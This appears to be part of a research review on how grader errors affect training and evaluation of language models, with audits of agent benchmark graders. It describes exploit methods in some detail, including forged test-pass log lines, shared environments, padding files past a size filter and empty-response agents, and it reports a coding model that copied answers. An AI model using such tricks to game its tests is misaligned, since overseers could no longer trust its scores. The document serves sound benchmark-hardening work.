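Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in their rewards. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% without flips. Other models are less robust. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when just 30% were flipped, although J was 0.4, which should only have slowed its learning.

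A grader that accepts many wrong answers may still be useful for training if its rejections are nearly always correct. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) proposes training on the rejections from such graders. How much a model can learn this way depends on how many wrong answers the grader catches. Public programming tests caught 82–91% of them, but a language model checking answers to olympiad problems caught only 9–13%.

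### The survey of 58 studies

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi) reviews 58 studies published up to September 2026. It concludes that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slow learning. Wrong acceptances that a model can learn to trigger make training plateau or collapse, sometimes even when they are rare at first. Systematic errors that a model can't trigger reduce accuracy gradually or have little effect.

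The difference between random and consistent grading errors explains several apparent contradictions between studies. Studies that found an imperfect grader good enough had mostly flipped rewards at random. A study that found noisy data destructive had used a model's own mistakes as the reference answers, so the grader consistently rewarded errors the model already tended to make.

The survey also shows that better graders can improve training less than their accuracy suggests. xVerify was far more accurate than the rule-based Math-Verify on fixed answers, but using it for reward added only 0.8 points.

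The evidence for this conclusion is narrower than the number of studies suggests. Gupta and Joshi applied Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors to studies that had not been designed to test it. Those studies used different models and training methods, so the survey compares the direction of their effects, not their size. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most tasks were mathematical, and few models had more than 32 billion parameters.

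Some of the Qwen results may also reflect memorized test questions. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Training this Qwen model with random rewards still raised its score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards, so almost any grader can look adequate on such a test. The arithmetic experiments avoid this problem because the researchers generated new sums.

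There is even less evidence that defenses work. Only seven of the studies tested a defense against triggerable wrong acceptances during training, each on one task or a few models. Researchers also disagree about whether to choose graders for high precision or for a high J.

The survey found no training studies of graders for long tasks in which an agent uses tools. Its evidence on those graders comes from audits, which can find exploitable flaws but can't show how often a model in training would learn to use them.

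## Code audits: lenient scoring in published benchmarks

A grader for a long agent task may have to check a repaired program, an altered database or the state of a whole computer. An auditor tests such a grader by reading the benchmark's evaluation code and trying to earn a high score without doing the tasks.

### An automated auditor

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) at UC Berkeley automated this work in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. Their program, BenchJack, directs a coding agent through an audit in three stages. The agent first maps how the benchmark runs and scores its tasks, noting every point where the evaluation code reads something that the tested model controls. It then searches the code for eight classes of flaw, which the researchers drew from past cases of reward hacking. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it, and keeps improving it.

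The exploit must use the benchmark's official entry point and can't change the benchmark beforehand. It may rely only on information and actions available to a model during a normal run.

BenchJack reported 219 distinct flaws across ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits earned near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks, and passed every task on six of those. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit worked on only one type of task and passed 300 of 903 tasks.

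These scores depend on how well the auditor searches. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, April 2026) reported that an earlier exploit agent scored 73% on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. BenchJack scored 100%.

### Which flaws come from tolerance

The middle column below sorts Wang and colleagues' classes by tolerance, applying the definition of a tolerant component to their examples. They don't sort the classes this way themselves. The last column counts the benchmarks for which they list the class as a major flaw, and some benchmarks have two such classes.

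| Flaw class | Tolerant reading? | Benchmarks with this major flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and grader share an environment | no | 4 |
| Agent can reach the answers | no | 2 |
| Grader runs the agent's text as code | sometimes | 2 |
| Agent's text enters an LLM judge's prompt unescaped | yes | 0 |
| Weak string matching | yes | 1 |
| Gaps in scoring logic | mostly | 1 |
| Grader trusts output that the agent can alter | sometimes | 4 |
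| Agent has unnecessary permissions | no | 0 |

The scoring gaps are often rules that fail open. Terminal-Bench counted an empty set of test results as a pass, because no test in the set had failed. When the scoring code in MLE-bench, a machine-learning benchmark, crashed on a submission, the grader returned no score, and later code didn't treat the missing score as a failure.

Two classes of flaw are harder to attribute to lenient scoring. AgentBench expected a list of strings but also accepted a single string, and the grader converted strings that looked like lists by running them as code. This combines tolerance with the fault that Sassaman and colleagues warned about, a parser far more powerful than its input requires. NetArena, a benchmark of network tasks, also runs the model's programs, but because the task requires it, not because the grader reads input leniently. SWE-bench Verified,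 which tests software repair, searched a log for lines reporting a passed test. A stricter pattern excludes badly formatted forgeries, but the agent's code can also print perfectly formatted ones.

Only two of the 14 entries in the last column belong to the classes that come mainly from tolerance. They are weak matching in WebArena, a web-browsing benchmark, and a scoring gap in MLE-bench. In both cases the agent could also access the answers, and the main exploits relied on that access. Even a perfectly strict grader would have accepted those answers, because they were correct.

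Tolerance looks more important in the detailed descriptions of the exploits. Six of the ten descriptions include weak matching, unescaped judge prompts or a scoring gap, though always alongside another class of flaw. Across all 219 flaws, Wang and colleagues found a concentration in leaked answers, code execution, scoring gaps and trusted output, and they rated weak matching and unescaped judge prompts as generally less severe.

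WebArena's perfect score was possible partly because, on tasks with an LLM judge, the mock model that played the agent also answered the calls to the judge and marked the answers correct. A real model under test couldn't do this.

### Repairing the benchmarks

The researchers then had a coding agent patch each benchmark and ran BenchJack again. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but BenchJack often found new ones.

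| Benchmark | Tasks hacked before | After one round of patches | Main remaining flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE | 100% | 100% | shared environment |
| MLE-bench | 99% | 99% | leaked answers |
| Terminal-Bench | 100% | 95% | shared environment |
| SkillsBench | 90% | 90% | shared environment |
| SWE-bench Verified | 100% | 80% | trusted output |
| NetArena | 99% | 69% | shared environment |
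| SWE-bench Pro | 100% | 23% | trusted output |
| AgentBench | 33% | 15% | leaked answers |
| OSWorld | 100% | 8% | scoring gap |
| WebArena | 100% | 6% | weak matching |

The last two rows come closest to showing the effect of tolerance alone. In WebArena, one fixed answer that listed many possible short answers passed 52 of 812 tasks, because the grader only checked whether the right one appeared anywhere in the text. OSWorld includes some impossible tasks, where the correct response is to give up. The patched grader required three other actions before giving up, so an agent that waited three times and then gave up passed 29 of 369 tasks without looking at them.

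The researchers ran three rounds of patching on AgentBench, OSWorld, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena, the four benchmarks where the first round had cut the hack rate by more than half. The rate fell below 10% on all four and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena. AgentBench started at 33%, although the abstract describes the results as a fall from near 100%.

This result covers only the benchmarks that were easiest to repair. A rate of zero means BenchJack found no further exploit, and a stronger auditor might find one. The same coding agent, Claude Code, produced both the attacks and the patches, so they may share blind spots.

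The hack rates also don't show whether the patched graders still accept honest work, and some of the patches probably reject it. MLE-bench now awards gold only to scores above a threshold, but in one competition the threshold equals the maximum score, so an honest perfect submission gets silver. SWE-bench Verified now refuses any submission that edits certain configuration files, although a genuine repair may need to edit them. In OSWorld, an agent that immediately recognizes that a task is impossible fails unless it first takes a pointless action.

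SkillsBench shows the opposite problem. Its patch deleted suspicious files only if they were below a certain size, to avoid deleting large legitimate ones. The new exploit padded its files past that limit, so the patch did not delete them.

Wang and colleagues recommend redesigning the benchmarks that stayed broken. The best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader read data produced outside the agent's control. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) adds that trusted scoring code isn't enough if it takes measurements inside an environment the agent controls. The paper describes one benchmark whose grader runs outside the agent's sandbox and recomputes the expected outputs on hidden data.

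### The agent that does nothing

An earlier audit, *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), examined ten benchmarks with a checklist and found that seven had flaws in how they judged results. One was τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the right result for these is an unchanged database. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks without any exploit.

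The grader in effect scored silence as a justified refusal. Requiring the agent to say that it can't make the change would distinguish the two.

τ-bench also searches replies for required text, so Zhu and colleagues tried an agent that output all the data. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, only 2 and 3.6 percentage points more than doing nothing. Loose text matching seems to have added little to the larger flaw.

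*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) tested 14 models on 50 of the airline tasks, and at least seven scored below the empty agent's 38%, including GPT-5 at 30%. A model that attempts an impossible task and changes the database fails that task, while an agent that does nothing passes it.

*AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, a summary of the same audit, reports that rigid scoring lowered agents' scores on OSWorld by 28 percentage points. The checker rejected correct actions because it looked for parts of web pages that the websites had since removed. In WebArena, strict string matching and a naive LLM judge together caused errors of 1.6 to 5.2 points in measured performance. The judge accepted "45 + 8 minutes", for example, when the right answer was 63 minutes.

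### A lenient rule that hardly mattered

*AMLworld-Compact* (Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for detecting money laundering and examines 1,000 outputs from seven models. Its code checked whether each model's written reasoning mentioned relevant features, typical laundering patterns and supporting evidence. The evidence check passed any nonempty reasoning that ended in a benign verdict.

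Removing the exception barely changed the result. The number of outputs that passed the wording checks but failed the answer check fell from 538 to 533. The exception could have helped only the 66 of those 538 that wrongly called laundering benign, and 61 of the 66 mentioned enough evidence to pass without it.

The corrected checks still passed 56.2% of outputs with a wrong verdict, compared with 84.5% of those with a right one. Their main weakness was checking for vocabulary without testing whether the transactions supported it.

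A different default, the benchmark scorer's treatment of missing predictions as benign, had a much larger effect. In one run, Qwen3.5-27B returned nothing for 38.7% of 3,753 transactions, nearly always because the request exceeded a length limit. The published counts imply that the scorer recorded 561 of 1,251 laundering cases as missed, although the model had called only about 11 of them benign. The scorer also counted about 900 harmless transactions as correctly classified, although the model had never assessed them.

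A monitor with this default would fail open on hundreds of laundering cases. Nitarach and colleagues revealed the problem by also reporting missing responses as a separate category.

### Testing graders with generated answers

*Fuzzing* means running a program on many generated inputs to expose its errors. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fuzzed graders for arithmetic answers, JSON tool calls and short Python programs. For each task, Ray wrote a deliberately faulty grader and a stricter one, then ran both on the same answers. Ray measured wrong acceptances, wrong rejections, and how often the faulty grader accepted an answer that the stricter one rejected. Each such disagreement points to a check that the faulty grader lacks.

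The faulty graders accepted 83.2% of wrong arithmetic answers, 86.9% of wrong tool calls and 55.7% of wrong programs. The strict graders accepted none. But Ray designed the strict graders and the test cases, so the zeros are weak evidence of how those graders would perform on other inputs. The tests of tool calls and programs also contained no right answers, so they couldn't measure how often the graders reject right answers.

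The step-by-step results are more informative. Ray added one check at a time to the tool-call grader and counted how many of 500 wrong calls still passed.

| Latest check added | Wrong calls accepted |
|---|---|
| Required fields are present | 437 |
| The tool name is right | 374 |
| The argument values are right | 187 |
| There are no extra fields | 124 |
| No field name appears twice | 62 |
| The output is exactly one JSON object | 0 |

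The checks on the tool name and argument values test content and removed 250 of the 437 wrong acceptances. The last three checks test form and removed the other 187. The exact split depends on Ray's mix of cases, but a grader that enforced only the format would clearly have missed many errors.

For arithmetic, requiring a marked final answer cut wrong acceptances from 83.3% to 23.3%. Adding a check for contradictory answers made no difference, but a tighter numerical comparison then eliminated the remaining wrong acceptances.

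Ray also tested existing open-source software on 60 wrong and 40 right arithmetic answers. Math-Verify accepted all 40 right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. In those 10, the correct value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer, so whether they count as wrong depends on what the task requires. A stricter grader based on the algebra library SymPy accepted all 40 right answers and none of the wrong ones, even though it could parse only 76 of the 100 answers, compared with 90 for Math-Verify.

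A third program, jsonschema, rejected all 80 wrong tool calls, but only because it couldn't parse any of them. Ray recommends reporting a grader's *coverage*, the share of inputs it can parse, along with its error rates. Xin similarly reported how often each grader returned a verdict.

A search that saw only the faulty grader's scores found a passing wrong answer within two attempts in 94 of 100 arithmetic trials and 98 of 100 tool-call trials. The search drew on a fixed pool of answer templates, so a model that had to invent its own might take longer.

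### What to test and publish

Several of these errors would have shown up in simple tests before release. In their 30-question checklist, Wang and colleagues tell developers to run an agent that gives empty responses on every task, and they treat any score above zero as a flaw. That is too strict for benchmarks where doing nothing is sometimes right, but publishing the score as a baseline would still help readers interpret other agents' scores.

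*PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) similarly reports a baseline for guessing. Random guesses would score about 25% on this reasoning benchmark, which uses exact matching, according to the paper. DeepSeek V3.2 scored 21.3% on the hardest questions, which a reader might take for limited ability without the baseline. The score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed badly or gave answers that the grader couldn't read.

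Ray proposes resolving that ambiguity by counting parse errors, rejections for wrong format, rejections for wrong content and accepted answers separately. Wang and colleagues also warn against silently leaving crashed tasks out of the total, which can raise a score just as lenient matching can. They recommend testing normalizers on answers that should *not* match. Zhu and colleagues add that graders searching for a substring should handle negation and answers that list every possibility.

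Publishing the raw outputs lets others apply a different scoring rule later. Nitarach and colleagues could measure the effect of their lenient rule because they had kept the outputs and could rescore them without rerunning the models. For training, all this should happen before the first run, since a model may learn to exploit any errors that remain.

### Whether models use the flaws

A code audit can prove that a flaw is exploitable, but not that any model on a leaderboard exploited it, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. They add that models might find some of BenchJack's exploits hard to construct.

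Only records of what models did can show actual exploitation. Wang and colleagues cite IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model that claimed 81.4% on SWE-bench but had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the projects' histories. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes two other models, found that all four of its agent benchmarks were open to similar copying or to web searches for solutions. It also mentions evidence of hacking in public leaderboard results. The Laguna developers removed the leaked histories, checked their own runs and found no significant reward hacking. These cases involve leaked answers, which stricter scoring wouldn't have prevented.

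Deciding what counts as exploitation takes judgment. *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, counts an exploitation attempt only if the agent acts and its commands show its purpose, because models reveal very different amounts of their reasoning. Language models read every run, and people checked each finding. The published data list every deliberate attempt found, along with eleven borderline cases the researchers didn't count.

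Lenient scoring can also inflate results even when no model exploits it. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) therefore records whether a score is misleading separately from how much the agent contributed, which ranges from nothing to building a mechanism around the flaw. For example, if a grader gives credit for an empty file, the score is misleading even though the agent contributed nothing. *TestJack* (2026) looks for incorrect solutions that passed a coding benchmark. An auditing agent writes more tests for each solution and must support every claim with evidence, such as a script whose output differs from the specification.
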